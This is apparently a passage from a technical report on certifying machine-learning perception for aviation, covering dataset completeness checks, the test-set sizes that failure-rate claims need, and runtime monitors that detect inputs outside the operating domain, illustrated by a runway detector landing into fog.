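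Companies often buy their labels or pay a third party to check them. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (Saeeda, 2025) studied annotation errors at six companies and four research institutes working on automated driving, and treated them as a problem of the whole supply chain. Practitioners found its classification of errors useful for tracing causes and reviewing suppliers. *Combating noisy labels in object detection datasets* (2022) found that safety standards dealt with label quality only weakly. ISO/TR 4804, a technical report on automated driving, calls for a labelling-quality report, but there was no standard procedure for reviewing labels. An applicant that buys labels therefore has to specify in the supplier's contract what counts as a correct label, which error rates are permitted and how they will be checked.

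## Testing whether the dataset is complete and representative

A dataset can be labelled correctly and still have no images of a signal at dawn or a wet runway. To find such gaps, a team compares the conditions recorded for each image against the specified domain, first one parameter at a time and then in combination. The team also has to work out how many cases it needs to support a claim about the model's failure rate, and it often has too few.

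### One parameter at a time

Picard and colleagues give a complete procedure for one parameter of the railway-signal reader, the sun's elevation, which changes the shadows in the landscape and can cause flare. A program uses the astronomy library Astropy to calculate the elevation for each image from its time and GPS position, and counts the images in each band of elevation. It then compares these counts with the histogram in the dataset's specification. The dataset passes if the error in each band is at most 10 per cent.

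The procedure doesn't make clear whether this means 10 percentage points or 10 per cent of the specified share. The invented figures below, for a dataset of 10,000 images, show how much the two readings differ.

| Sun's elevation | Specified share | Images in dataset | Error in percentage points | Error relative to specified share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below the horizon | 50% | 5,200 | +2 | +4% |
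| 0° to 10° | 10% | 300 | −7 | −70% |
| 10° to 30° | 20% | 2,300 | +3 | +15% |
| Above 30° | 20% | 2,200 | +2 | +10% |

This dataset has less than a third of the low-sun images it should have, yet it passes when the deviation is measured in percentage points, and would pass even with no low-sun images. It fails in two bands when the deviation is measured relative to the specified share.

The relative measure is therefore more useful, but a small dataset can fail it by chance. If a team draws 1,000 images at random from exactly the specified conditions, it can expect 100 in the low-sun band, but over a quarter of the time it will get fewer than 90 or more than 110. With about 3,600 images, the risk of that band missing its expected count by more than 10 per cent falls to roughly 5 per cent. A band with a specified share of 5 per cent would need about 7,600 images for the same risk.

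The sun's direction matters too, because a low sun is in the camera's view only when the train is heading towards it. Trains going either way count towards the same band, so a team could fill that band with westbound morning trains and still have no flare in the dataset. The team would find this gap by checking the angle between the sun and the camera, which it could calculate if it also recorded the direction of travel.

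### Combinations of conditions

Suppose the specification calls for equal numbers of images from dry days, rainy days, dry nights and rainy nights. A team collects 5,000 images on dry nights and 5,000 on rainy days. Half of the images show night and half show rain, so the dataset passes separate checks for time of day and rain, but it contains no rainy nights. It would even count as representative under the definition that Cappi and colleagues use, which requires only the distribution of each parameter to match.

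A check on pairs of parameters would find this gap but could miss another. Suppose the windscreen can also be clean or dirty, and the team collects equal numbers of images in four conditions:

- dry day, clean windscreen
- rainy night, clean windscreen
- dry night, dirty windscreen
- rainy day, dirty windscreen

Every pair of values now appears in a quarter of the images, as it should, but still no image shows a rainy night through a dirty windscreen, which is probably the hardest case.

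Checking every combination quickly becomes impossible. If a team divides each of the landing cone's six parameters into ten bins, there are $10^6$ combinations. Checking only pairs of parameters reduces this to 1,500 cells, because there are 15 pairs with 100 cells each. The table shows how thinly the 14,433 training images of the original LARD dataset would be spread.

| Parameters checked together | Number of cells | Average images per cell |
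|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 1,443 |
| 2 | 1,500 | 144 |
| 3 | 20,000 | 14 |
| 4 | 150,000 | 1.4 |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 0.014 |

If a generator draws each parameter independently and uniformly, a dataset of this size will almost certainly fill every cell for three parameters but leave about 24 per cent of the cells for four parameters empty. The team has to remove impossible combinations before it calculates coverage, because their cells should be empty. For example, LARD 2.0 allows a roll of 25° only at long range.

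Real recordings have less regular gaps, and someone has to search for them. The French testing laboratory LNE, Airbus Protect and the software company Numalis tried one search method in MLEAP, a project they carried out for EASA from 2022 to 2024. EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), the project's final report, describes a program that starts with broad groups, such as all women, and narrows them by adding attributes, such as a role or an accent. If a group has fewer records than a chosen threshold, the program reports it and does not search within it, because every narrower group inside it must also fall short.

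The MLEAP team applied this method to recordings of air traffic control speech. It found too few women with Italian, Portuguese or Chinese accents, and recommended checking the model's performance closely in such groups. The team couldn't do the same for photographs of aircraft damage, because these came with little information about the conditions in which people took them.

The speech recordings also show how an overall share can mislead. Women made 25.3 per cent of the recordings, compared with a reference figure of 4.9 per cent for women among pilots, controllers and maintenance technicians. However, they made 5.6 per cent of the pilots' recordings, close to the reference of about 5 per cent, and 49.5 per cent of the controllers' recordings, where the reference was 20 per cent. Removing women's recordings at random to correct the total would leave too few from female pilots.

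### How many cases a claim needs

Coverage checks show which conditions appear in a dataset, but not whether it has enough examples. EASA's report lists several rules of thumb for the size of a training set, including tens, hundreds or thousands of examples per class, 20 per cent more examples than input features, and ten examples per model parameter. Under the rule for features, a model with 80 inputs needs 96 examples, while one that takes greyscale images of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels has a million inputs and needs 1.2 million examples. None of these rules accounts for the failure rate the application can tolerate.

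The report also suggests measuring accuracy with increasing amounts of training data and fitting a curve:

$$y = 100 + b_1 x^{b_2}$$

Here $y$ is the accuracy in per cent, $x$ is the number of training examples, and the team estimates $b_1$ and $b_2$ from its results. If accuracy is 80 per cent with 1,000 examples and 90 per cent with 10,000, the error halves with each tenfold increase in data. Reaching 99 per cent would take about 21 million examples if the curve kept its shape that far. A team that got this result would do better to look for conditions in which the model fails than to collect more of the same data.

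The size of the test set is easier to calculate. If the true failure rate is $p$, the probability that $n$ independent cases all succeed is $(1-p)^n$. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, the team needs enough cases to make this probability no more than 5 per cent when $p$ is 0.001:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 2{,}995$$

About 3,000 cases without a failure are therefore enough. If one case fails, the team needs about 4,740 cases in total to make the same claim. It has to choose the number before testing, because adding cases until the result looks good reduces the confidence below 95 per cent.

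Estimating a failure rate takes more cases than showing that it is below a limit. *Hoeffding's inequality* limits the probability that the observed rate $\hat p$ differs from the true rate by $\varepsilon$ or more:

$$P(|\hat p-p|\ge\varepsilon)\le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

For a margin of one percentage point and 95 per cent confidence, this gives $n \ge \ln 40/(2\times0.01^2)$, or about 18,400 cases. The result holds for any failure rate, including the worst case, where about half the cases fail and the observed rate varies most from sample to sample.

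When failures are rare, the results vary much less. *Bernstein's inequality* takes account of this by including the variance $\sigma^2$, which for a failure rate is $p(1-p)$:

$$P(|\hat p-p|\ge\varepsilon)\le 2\exp\left(-\frac{n\varepsilon^2}{2\sigma^2+2\varepsilon/3}\right)$$

If the true rate is 1 per cent, the same margin now requires only about 980 cases. But the team doesn't know the variance, because it depends on the rate they are trying to measure. Picard and colleagues recommend bounds of this type for sizing datasets and cite a version that uses the variance observed in the test. That version requires about 2,700 cases, still only about a seventh of Hoeffding's figure.

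The difference between Hoeffding's and Bernstein's inequalities is much greater for the low failure rates that matter in safety work. A margin of one percentage point is useless for a rate of 1 in 1,000. For a margin of 0.05 percentage points at that rate, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 7.4 million cases and Bernstein's about 34,400.

All these figures describe the average over the conditions in the test set. If rainy nights make up 1 per cent of 3,000 cases, the team has only 30 rainy-night cases. Even with no failures in those cases, the failure rate on rainy nights could be as high as 9.5 per cent at the same level of confidence. The example requirement given earlier for the runway detector is 50 images in each of 48 cells of the cone, and no failures in a cell would show only that its failure rate is below about 5.8 per cent. Showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 in every cell would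 take about 144,000 images.

A team can test rare conditions more heavily without distorting the overall rate if it weights the results. Suppose it tests 3,000 ordinary cases with 3 failures and 3,000 rainy nights with 60. If rainy nights make up 1 per cent of operation, the overall failure rate is

$$0.99\times0.1\% + 0.01\times2\% \approx 0.12\%$$

Pooling the results without weighting them would give 1.05 per cent, almost nine times as high. Weighting partly resolves the trade-off that *MLEAP* (Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues) describes between matching reality and including enough rare cases. The team still has to know how common rainy nights are, which it can't learn from the images.

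Another approach is to calculate a limit on a network's errors from its complexity and its results on the training data. MLEAP tested several of these limits, called *generalisation bounds*. Galibert and colleagues report that the bounds could be precise for networks of moderate size but were inconclusive for deep networks. An applicant with a deep runway detector therefore still has to rely mainly on separate test data.

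### Why successive frames aren't independent

The calculations above require independent cases, but frames from the same video aren't independent. A camera that takes ten images a second during a ten-second approach to a signal produces 100 images of the same signal, in the same weather and through the same windscreen. If the model misreads one because of glare, it will probably misread the next one too.

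Statisticians allow for this with an effective sample size. For groups of $m$ images whose results have a correlation of $\rho$ within each group, $n$ images are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 100 frames per signal and a correlation of 0.5, 3,000 frames are worth only about 59 independent cases. Recording at a higher frame rate would increase the number of images but add almost no evidence.

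Nearly identical frames also inflate the test score if they appear in both the training and test sets, so the team should keep all images from one approach in the same set. To measure how well the model performs on signals that weren't in its training data, the team should keep all images of each signal in the same set, even those from different journeys.

EASA's report warns against augmenting a dataset before dividing it, because a rotated or brightened copy of a training image could then end up in the test set.

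Generated images of landings are also related if they show the same runway. Cappi and colleagues describe a trade-off in how many images to generate per runway. With thousands, many are taken from similar positions in the cone, and the model may overfit. With only a few dozen, the dataset may miss the extremes of each parameter, and the team has to enter the corners of many more runways to get the same number of images.

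The original LARD training set has about 450 images for each of its 32 runways. If results on the same runway had a correlation of even 0.1, a test set with that structure would give only about as much information as 310 independent images. The number of runways matters most for estimating how many of the world's runways the detector can handle. A detector that worked on 32 randomly chosen runways could still have trouble with up to 9 per cent of all runways, however many images the team made of each.

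### What MLEAP found on aviation data

MLEAP reviewed more than 80 references and identified over 15 factors that affect whether a dataset is complete and representative. The team then tried several methods on small public datasets and applied the suitable ones to three aviation tasks: transcribing air traffic control speech, detecting damage in photographs of aircraft, and avoiding collisions between drones and other aircraft. EASA's report warns that its verdicts on representativeness demonstrate a method and don't indicate the actual quality of the datasets.

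#### A table with every combination

For collision avoidance, the networks have to reproduce a lookup table with 94,404,960 entries. The team examined the table with principal component analysis, which combines many columns into a few axes so that people can look for empty areas in a plot. The plot had regular gaps that the team couldn't fully explain. It later found that each input takes only a few values: 10 for the time to loss of vertical separation, 12 for each aircraft's speed, 39 for distance, and 41 for each of two angles.

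Multiplying these gives

$$10\times12\times12\times39\times41\times41=94{,}404{,}960$$

which is exactly the number of entries. The table is therefore a complete grid, with one entry for each combination of values, and the gaps in the plot are probably just the spaces between grid points.

A different method gave an apparently contradictory result. The team adapted a test for demographic bias in which experts define the groups that matter and check whether each has enough data. The team sorted the distances between aircraft into four risk bands and found 94.87 per cent of the entries in the safest band, beyond 2,000 feet, and none between 1,001 and 2,000 feet. It blamed a poor choice of bands, but the counts also show that the grid has one distance up to 500 feet, one between 501 and 1,000 feet, and 37 beyond 2,000 feet.

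Whether the dataset is complete depends on the operating domain. If the network only has to reproduce the table, the dataset contains an example for every input. But in flight, two aircraft can be 1,500 feet apart, and the table has no entry for that distance. The specification has to define the correct answer between grid points before anyone can test the network there.

#### Photographs of damaged aircraft

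The inspection data are very uneven, as a count with the data-quality tool Cleanlab shows.

| | Dents | Lightning strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 3,659 | 28 |
| Validation images | 1,044 | 6 |
| Test images | 522 | 3 |
| Near-duplicates in the training set | 143 | 2 |

The project's target for this task was 95 per cent accuracy. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the model meets this target would take at least 59 independent cases without an error, so three test images are far too few. Even if the model got all three right, its error rate could be as high as 63 per cent at the same confidence level.

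To enlarge the dataset, the team made 20 altered copies of each lightning-strike image and five of each dent image. In the plots, the lightning-strike images then filled the space more evenly, which the team took as a sign of better completeness. The pattern for dents changed noticeably, which could mean that the copies had made those data less representative. Altered copies can make a model less sensitive to lighting or rotation, but they don't add any new strikes, so the team's conclusion about completeness is too strong.

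The other methods had limited value here:

- *Cleanlab* flagged three labels as possibly wrong, but in each case the label was right and the model had missed something. The tool had to use images from training and validation, because the test set was small and produced no alerts. Its simpler checks were more useful, and found that about 7 per cent of the dent images were blurry in all three sets.
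- *Entropy* measures how varied the pixel values in an image are. The team found values of about 7 bits, compared with calculated maximums of 19.6 for dents and 23.9 for lightning strikes, and concluded that the images were simple. Those maximums assume that every pixel could have a different value. If the images had the usual 256 grey levels, the maximum was 8 bits, and the images were close to it.
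- *Neuron coverage* records which parts of a network respond to a set of images. The team saw signs of robust learning and a good match between the training and test data. It based this on the lightning-strike test set, which has three images.
- *Feature-space metrics*, which describe how a trained network separates its classes, were inconclusive because they don't suit object detection.

These results support the team's main recommendation never to rely on a single method. The team advises combining domain-based checks before training with checks on the trained model, whose errors can reveal conditions that nobody thought to specify. The domain serves as the reference because the real distribution of conditions is usually unknown. According to EASA's report, developers can reasonably start by documenting how they addressed each factor that affects completeness and representativeness, which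 method they used and why. Experts can then judge whether this is sufficient.

The MLEAP report describes data-quality management as an immature field, and measuring a dataset directly against reality as an open challenge. Galibert and colleagues add that methods for classification are reasonably well developed, but those for other tasks, such as transcription, are much less so. An applicant therefore can't cite MLEAP as a ready-made way to comply. The report also expresses the contractors' opinions, which don't necessarily reflect EASA's.

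### The checks on LARD

Cappi and colleagues checked the original LARD dataset for the runway detector mostly by plotting distributions and comparing them by eye. For completeness, they plotted the aircraft's position in each synthetic image. The training images span the whole cone, and the smaller set of synthetic test images covers a variety of positions. A map shows airports around the world, with different runway surfaces, widths and markings, and surroundings that include grass, snow, cities, water and mountains. However, without a target for each type of surface or terrain, nobody can tell whether there is enough of each.

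For representativeness, they compared image properties in the training and test sets:

- *Runway position.* The centres of the runways are mostly near the middle of the image. Few or none are near the top or bottom, partly because the permitted pitch angles keep them out and partly because users have to crop the watermark. The real images have a slight bias towards the bottom right, apparently because of where the cameras were in the cockpit.
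- *Box shape.* Most boxes around the runway have a height between 0.5 and 1.5 times their width.
- *Runway area within the box.* Most runways fill between 20 and 80 per cent of their box. A runway seen from one side runs diagonally across its box and fills less of it.
- *Box size.* The vast majority of boxes have an area larger than 25 by 25 pixels, which Cappi and colleagues consider large enough for a person to detect the runway. Very few boxes are large, which could bias the detector close to the runway.

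Geometry partly explains the shortage of large boxes. With the focal length of 2,000 pixels assumed earlier, a 45 m runway is between 16 and 32 pixels wide throughout the farther half of the approach. It is more than 200 pixels wide only within 450 m, which is less than 6 per cent of the range. A generator that spreads images evenly over distance therefore produces very uneven box sizes. The specification should set out which distribution the data must match, distance or box size, because the same images could pass one check and fail the other.

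Distance was harder to compare because the real images come from videos that give only the time left until landing. Cappi and colleagues used this time as a substitute for distance, reasoning that aircraft land at similar speeds, and rescaled the distances to compare the shapes of the two distributions. Both have many images close to the runway and a fair number farther away. The substitute is rough, since one minute before landing an aircraft flying at 120 knots is about 3,700 m away and one flying at 150 knots is about 4,600 m away.

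The main limit of these comparisons is that Cappi and colleagues assume the test set faithfully represents the domain and check the training set against it. This can reveal a mismatch between the sets, but not a condition missing from both. The same generator produced the synthetic images in each set, so similar distributions are unsurprising. Comparing each set with the specified domain would be a stronger test, but the specification would need to give a distribution for every parameter.

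### From synthetic images to real ones

Cappi and colleagues used synthetic images because labelling enough real ones to train the detector would have cost too much. They show a frame from a real landing beside versions of the same scene from Google Earth Studio and Microsoft Flight Simulator, and note a strong similarity in the runway's surroundings despite different weather. They say that a team needs a rationale and a verification activity before it can accept synthetic images, and leave both to future work. A person's impression of similarity isn't enough to justify accepting the images, because a network can rely on details that people ignore.

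Checks on position and attitude don't show whether synthetic images are suitable. All five LARD 2.0 sources used the same cone, yet the detector trained only on X-Plane images did poorly on images from the other four. Good results across all five sources wouldn't show that the images are suitable either. If every simulator leaves out dirt on the lens or sensor noise, a detector could do well on every source and still fail with a real camera.

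A direct test is to train a detector on synthetic images and run it on real ones. A lower score on the real images may be due to the simulator, but also to harder weather, unusual runways or positions outside the cone. To separate these from the simulator's effect, the team could recreate each real image in the simulator, with the same runway, aircraft position and attitude, and compare the detector's results on each pair. If the detector finds the runway only in the synthetic version, the cause must lie in what the simulator leaves out or draws differently, including the weather.

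The 103 hand-labelled real images in the original LARD dataset can't be used for this comparison because they have no record of the aircraft's exact position, and there are too few of them. Even if the images were independent, Hoeffding's inequality would give a margin of about 13 percentage points either way for the detection rate, and frames from the same landing are not independent. An applicant would need to record its own approaches with the camera intended for the aircraft. A few hundred approaches could reveal large faults in the simulator, but showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 on real images would take about 3,000 independent approaches without a failure.

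## Handling inputs from outside the domain

A neural network has no built-in way to reject an image. It performs the same calculation on any input of the right size, so it processes a frame full of cloud just as it does a clear view of a runway. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) describes a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes. It classifies 93.7 per cent of the original images correctly, but only 37.9 per cent after strong brightening. It labels one overexposed photograph of a frog as a ship.

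The confidence score that comes with an answer isn't a reliable warning. Classifiers usually calculate it with the *softmax* function, which turns the raw score $z_i$ for each class into a share of 1:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

A classification network's confidence depends only on the differences between its raw scores. Suppose a network that distinguishes green signals from red ones scores a clear green signal 6 for green and 1 for red, which gives 99.3 per cent confidence in green. A green shop sign that scores only 2 and −3 gets the same confidence. A runway detector can at least return no box, but the rest of the system can't distinguish an image with no runway from one in which the detector missed the runway.

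### A response for each kind of input

In *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, Kaakai and colleagues list examples of what could go wrong with each kind of data and what engineers could do about it. The lists are not meant to be complete.

| Input | Possible effect | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| In the model's domain and used in learning | Poor results on particular known inputs | Recognise these inputs, then mask them, replace their values or switch to another function |
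| In the model's domain but new | Poor results in some regions | Detect those regions, watch for drift in the data, use an alternative function, or limit or replace outputs |
| At an extreme of the model's domain | Model malfunction | Monitor extreme values, keep the aircraft within its safe envelope, or switch functions |
| Outside the model's domain but inside the constituent's | Model malfunction | Filter or mask the input in pre-processing, or use an alternative function |
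| Outside the constituent's domain | Constituent malfunction | Detect the input in the subsystem and use a function without machine learning |
| Inlier (a faulty value that looks normal) | Wrong response | Cross-check against dissimilar inputs |
| Novelty (a point that a missing parameter would have excluded) | Wrong response | Limit or replace outputs that leave their permitted range |

When an input is outside the model's domain but inside the constituent's, the constituent is responsible for handling it. For a take-off below sea level, for instance, the constituent has to keep the input away from the model and still produce a control setting, perhaps from a conventional table. Kaakai and colleagues suggest detecting such inputs in the surrounding subsystem, but the constituent still has to produce the setting. A freighter at Mach 0.45 is outside both domains as specified, so the subsystem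 has to operate without the constituent.

Cross-checks work only if the two inputs can't share the same fault. In the take-off example, a scaling error turned 20,000 feet into 2,000. A second altitude sensor would reveal the error if its readings went through separate software, but not if the same faulty routine scaled both. Limits on outputs are weaker still, because they catch a wrong control setting only if it would be wrong in every permitted condition. A setting suited to a slower aircraft may fall within the limits.

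### Checks on measurable conditions

Runtime monitors have to detect an unsuitable input or output before the system can apply any of these responses. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) quotes the monitoring objectives from EASA's 2024 concept paper. The applicant has to monitor whether inputs stay within the specified range and distribution, and whether outputs stay within the specified performance limits and level of confidence. EASA has based its rulemaking on the concept paper.

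Dario and colleagues in Toulouse classify monitors by whether they examine the operating conditions, the input data, or what the model has computed from that data. Monitors of operating conditions check readings from other sensors against fixed limits. Engineers can verify and certify such rules much like ordinary software.

The German Aerospace Center tested this kind of monitor on a six-rotor drone that detects people on a landing pad. The drone was allowed to fly at up to 100 m and 15 m/s, but its detector's domain was limited to heights of 20 to 50 m, speeds of up to 10 m/s and camera angles within 10° of vertical. Torens and colleagues deliberately flew outside these limits on some of their twelve flights, using mannequins instead of people. They labelled 587 randomly chosen images.

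| | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| All labelled images | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Images inside the detector's domain | 0.96 | 0.87 |

*Precision* is the share of detections that are correct, and *recall* is the share of mannequins that the detector finds. The improvement is large, but it is partly due to the choice of flights, since a mannequin seen from 80 m is half as tall in the image as one seen from 40 m. The detector still missed about one mannequin in eight under conditions that the monitor accepted.

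Conditions can also feed into a score instead of a yes-or-no check. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) combines measured fog, rain and light with the uncertainty of the model and its data. It applies this method to automated parking and refines the domain's limits with rules learned from simulation. One rule accepts a fast car in heavy rain when the value for fog is below 2,615 and rejects it above that. The paper's table measures fog as visibility in metres, so the rule would reject the car in clearer conditions. Either the simulation used another scale or the rule reflects a chance pattern in the data, so an expert needs to review learned limits before a monitor uses them.

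### Detectors that judge the image

Some conditions have no dedicated sensor, so a monitor has to detect them from the image. *Out-of-distribution* (OOD) detectors identify inputs unlike the training data. The German team, and later Dario and colleagues, measured brightness, saturation, entropy and the quantity of edges in each training image. The monitor can flag an image if any of these measures is more extreme than nearly all the training values, or if their combination is unusual.

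For one flight, the team stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens to blur the view. The blurred images scored at most 0.01 for edges, while images from the other flights scored at least 0.1. The other three properties barely changed, so a monitor without the edge measurement would probably have failed to detect the blur.

As part of Confiance.ai, Kaakai and Raffi (*Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models*, 2023) set limits on brightness and blur for Renault's weld-inspection model. They altered images until the model's score dropped sharply and set the limits at that point. An alarm therefore means that the model is likely to do badly, not only that the image is unusual. However, the team has to measure the limits again whenever it retrains the model.

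LNE, the testing laboratory that took part in MLEAP, evaluated these monitors on 11,000 images. It counted an alarm as justified if the image had a medium or severe fault.

| Fault | Share of alarms that were justified | Share of faulty images that raised an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical motion blur | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Horizontal motion blur | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Too dark | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| Too light | 0.75 | 1.0 |

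The monitors missed few faulty images, but Kaakai and Raffi consider the number of false alarms too high. The share of alarms that are justified also depends on how many of the test images are faulty. If half the images had been too dark, for example, the figures for darkness would mean that the monitor also flagged about 26 per cent of the acceptable ones. At that rate, nearly all of its alarms would be false in a factory with few dark images. That is tolerable if an inspector can look at the weld again, but there is much less time to check again when an aircraft is on approach.

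### Checks on what the model produces

Other monitors examine the model's output or the values inside the network. The simplest ones reject detections with low confidence. Others compare the outputs of several models, or check whether the bounding box around a runway has a plausible shape and moves smoothly from one frame to the next.

Dario and colleagues used a *box-abstraction* monitor. They recorded the values in the network's last layer before the output for every correct detection in the training set, grouped similar ones, and drew the smallest box that contains each group. In operation, the monitor rejects a detection whose values fall outside all the boxes. If the detector misses the runway altogether, the monitor has no values to check.

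Checks over time can help with missed runways. Kaakai and Raffi propose combining checks on the current output with checks on the recent past, which could find an unexpected oscillation, and on the near future, which could show that an output is heading towards its limit. They assume that a well-designed system tolerates a single wrong answer, so persistent errors matter more. Their published results cover only the checks on the current output.

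Valentin and colleagues propose checking the network's internal representation for the features it normally relies on to locate a runway, such as the runway's edges and threshold markings. If those features are missing, the system should discard the answer. The check is meant to catch images that look valid and produce a confident output for the wrong reasons. It depends on having correctly identified the useful features, which the team's test for content can't guarantee.

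### A landing into fog

One landing can illustrate the three kinds of monitor. An aircraft starts its final approach in daylight, 3 nautical miles from the aiming point, and the latest airport report gives good visibility. At 140 knots (72 m/s), the aircraft will reach the aiming point in 77 seconds. Fog has begun to cover the runway since the report.

The landing passes the check on measurable conditions because the aircraft's position and attitude are inside the cone and the time of day is right. Dario and colleagues' monitor checks only the cone, because the LARD dataset has no weather information. A monitor on a real aircraft could also use the airport's reported visibility, but here that report is out of date.

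The image check has a better chance of detecting fog, because fog makes an image paler and removes edges. If visibility $V$ is the distance at which contrast drops to 5 per cent, the share of contrast left at distance $d$ in uniform fog is $0.05^{d/V}$. With a visibility of 3,000 m, only 0.4 per cent of the runway's contrast remains when the aircraft is 3 nautical miles away, compared with 37 per cent when it is 1,000 m away. The monitor could therefore raise an alarm early in the approach and cancel it later, although the fog hasn't changed.

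Dario and colleagues tested the image and box-abstraction monitors on 2,212 synthetic runway images with fog added at three strengths. They counted a frame as wrong if the detector missed the runway, reported a false one or placed the box too inaccurately. The table restates their results as shares of the wrong frames and of the correct ones.

| Fog | Frames the detector gets wrong | Image check rejects | Box-abstraction check rejects | Frames both accept |
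|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 24% | 37% of wrong, 41% of correct | 21% of wrong, 10% of correct | 53% |
| Medium | 26% | 76% of wrong, 79% of correct | 22% of wrong, 12% of correct | 19% |
| Heavy | 29% | 96% of wrong, 94% of correct | 27% of wrong, 13% of correct | 4% |

The image check is good at recognising thick fog, but poor at telling which frames the detector gets wrong. In light and medium fog, it rejects correct frames slightly more often than wrong ones. The box-abstraction check is more selective, but misses about three-quarters of the errors. The detector is still wrong in 20 to 27 per cent of the frames that both checks accept. Unlike real fog, the added fog also doesn't get thicker with distance.

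An applicant may be right to reject all foggy frames, even those the runway detector gets right. The detector's domain excludes fog, so no evidence supports its answers in fog. Dario and colleagues accept a high rejection rate for such images because such images are rare in practice.

The results on clean images are weaker. Some of these images were outside the landing cone, so the team could test all three monitors together. The detector alone was wrong in 20.2 per cent of frames. The monitors rejected about 48 per cent of the frames it got wrong, but also 39 per cent of those it got right, so it was still wrong in 17.7 per cent of the frames they accepted. Rejecting the same number of frames at random would have removed about 41 per cent of the errors. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement each other but make the system unavailable too often for safety-critical use.

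The image check also misses medium frosted-glass blur. On images with this blur, the detector was wrong in 38.6 per cent of frames, but the monitor rejected 19 per cent, about the same as on clean images. Tests on fog and sensor noise alone would not have revealed this.

### Unusual inputs and wrong answers

The fog results fit an argument that Guérin and colleagues made in 2022. They distinguish between inputs that come from a different distribution than the training data and inputs *outside the model's scope*, which they define as those the model gets wrong. Rejecting an unusual image that the model gets right makes the system less available, and accepting an ordinary image that it gets wrong makes the system less safe.

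The boundary of a distribution is also hard to define. In the brightness example, the network is still right about 80 per cent of the time after moderate brightening, and nobody can say objectively whether those images are outside the distribution. It is much easier to tell whether an answer is wrong, as long as the test images have correct labels.

Guérin and colleagues measured the difference by simulating a perfect OOD detector with labels that marked which images came from outside. They tested two network designs on three image collections, each paired with nine types of outside data, for a total of 54 scenarios. The outside data included new classes, altered brightness or blur, and *adversarial attacks*, which are small changes made deliberately to cause errors.

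Even with new classes, which the network can't classify correctly, the perfect detector caught a median of less than 93 per cent of errors. It missed the rest because the network also made mistakes on ordinary images. The detector did worse with altered images and attacks, where it also rejected many correct answers.

These figures depend on the proportion of test images that come from outside the domain. Suppose only 1 image in 1,000 comes from outside, and the network gets all of those wrong and 6.3 per cent of ordinary images wrong, as in the brightness example. A perfect OOD detector would catch fewer than 2 per cent of the errors. In service, improving the model's accuracy inside its domain could therefore prevent far more errors than improving the detector.

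Guérin and colleagues also compared six existing monitors and found that their rankings changed depending on whether the test measured detection of outside images or of wrong answers. An applicant who chose a monitor for its OOD score could so choose the wrong one. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to set monitors' alarm thresholds, therefore judges a monitor by whether it rejects wrong answers and accepts correct ones.

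The same reasoning led to a small improvement in training monitors. One network misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and engineers would normally use those images as examples of safe data. When the team left misclassified images out, a box-abstraction monitor caught 77 per cent of errors on average, up from 75 per cent, and about 68 per cent of its alarms were still correct. Dario and colleagues used this method for their runway monitor.

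A certification case needs both kinds of test. Testing against errors shows whether the monitor makes the function safer, but the applicant must also show that the system detects when it has left the domain.

### How often an alarm is right

Even an apparently accurate detector gives mostly false alarms when real problems are rare. Suppose 1 frame in 1,000 is outside the domain, and a detector catches 95 per cent of those but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. In a million frames:

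- 1,000 are outside, and the detector flags 950 of them.
- 999,000 are inside, and the detector flags 49,950 of them.

The share of alarms that are right is

$$\frac{950}{950+49{,}950}\approx1.9\%$$

At ten frames a second, the 77-second approach produces 770 frames and about 38 false alarms. A system that handed over to the pilot at the first alarm would almost never complete a landing. For half the alarms to be right, the detector could flag only about 0.1 per cent of normal frames.

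Waiting for several alarms in a row filters out fewer false alarms than it would if frames were independent, because successive frames are related and false alarms come in runs. With independent frames, a system that required three alarms in a row would falsely react to 0.0125 per cent of normal groups of three and still catch 86 per cent of groups outside the domain. About 87 per cent of its reactions would then be right. But a runway with unusual paint could trigger the monitor throughout an approach, so the team has to measure false alarms per approach as well as per frame.

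### Staying inside the domain and handing over

The need for alarms is smaller if the system can avoid leaving its domain. *Towards an Operational Design Domain That Supports the Safety Argumentation* presents four strategies for self-driving vehicles, which FFI's *ESPLANADE Public Report* (2020), from a Swedish vehicle-research programme, describes with examples. They also suit the runway detector:

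- *Build the limit into the function.* A vehicle can have a fixed maximum speed. The landing software could refuse to start more than 3 nautical miles from the runway.
- *Check the condition before starting.* The crew could confirm daylight and acceptable weather before the approach.
- *Fix the condition in advance.* The function could work only at listed runways whose markings meet the requirements.
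- *Measure the condition during operation.* Position, attitude and developing fog need this.

Only the last strategy depends on a runtime monitor, so the others are preferable wherever possible. For fog, a check before the approach helps but can't replace monitoring.

Once a monitor raises an alarm, something else has to take over. The American standard practice ASTM F3269-21 describes a safety monitor that supervises a complex function and switches to a *recovery function* when needed. According to Torens and colleagues, the standard doesn't specify when or how to switch, so the applicant has to work out the limits.

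In the fog landing, that limit depends largely on the available time. The LARD 2.0 cone ends 280 m before the threshold, where an aircraft on a 3° path is about 30 m above the ground. If the pilot needs eight seconds to understand the situation and take control, the aircraft descends about 30 m in that time, so a handover that began at the end of the cone would finish at touchdown. EASA requires the system to inform the user in time to correct the problem, so the warning has to come well before the end of the cone.

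A monitor that predicts when a system is about to leave its domain could provide more time to react. *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* presents a way to learn monitors that make this prediction from a sequence of observations. For the landing, such a monitor might respond to a steady loss of contrast, though approaching a fog bank would change the image differently from flying through uniform fog.

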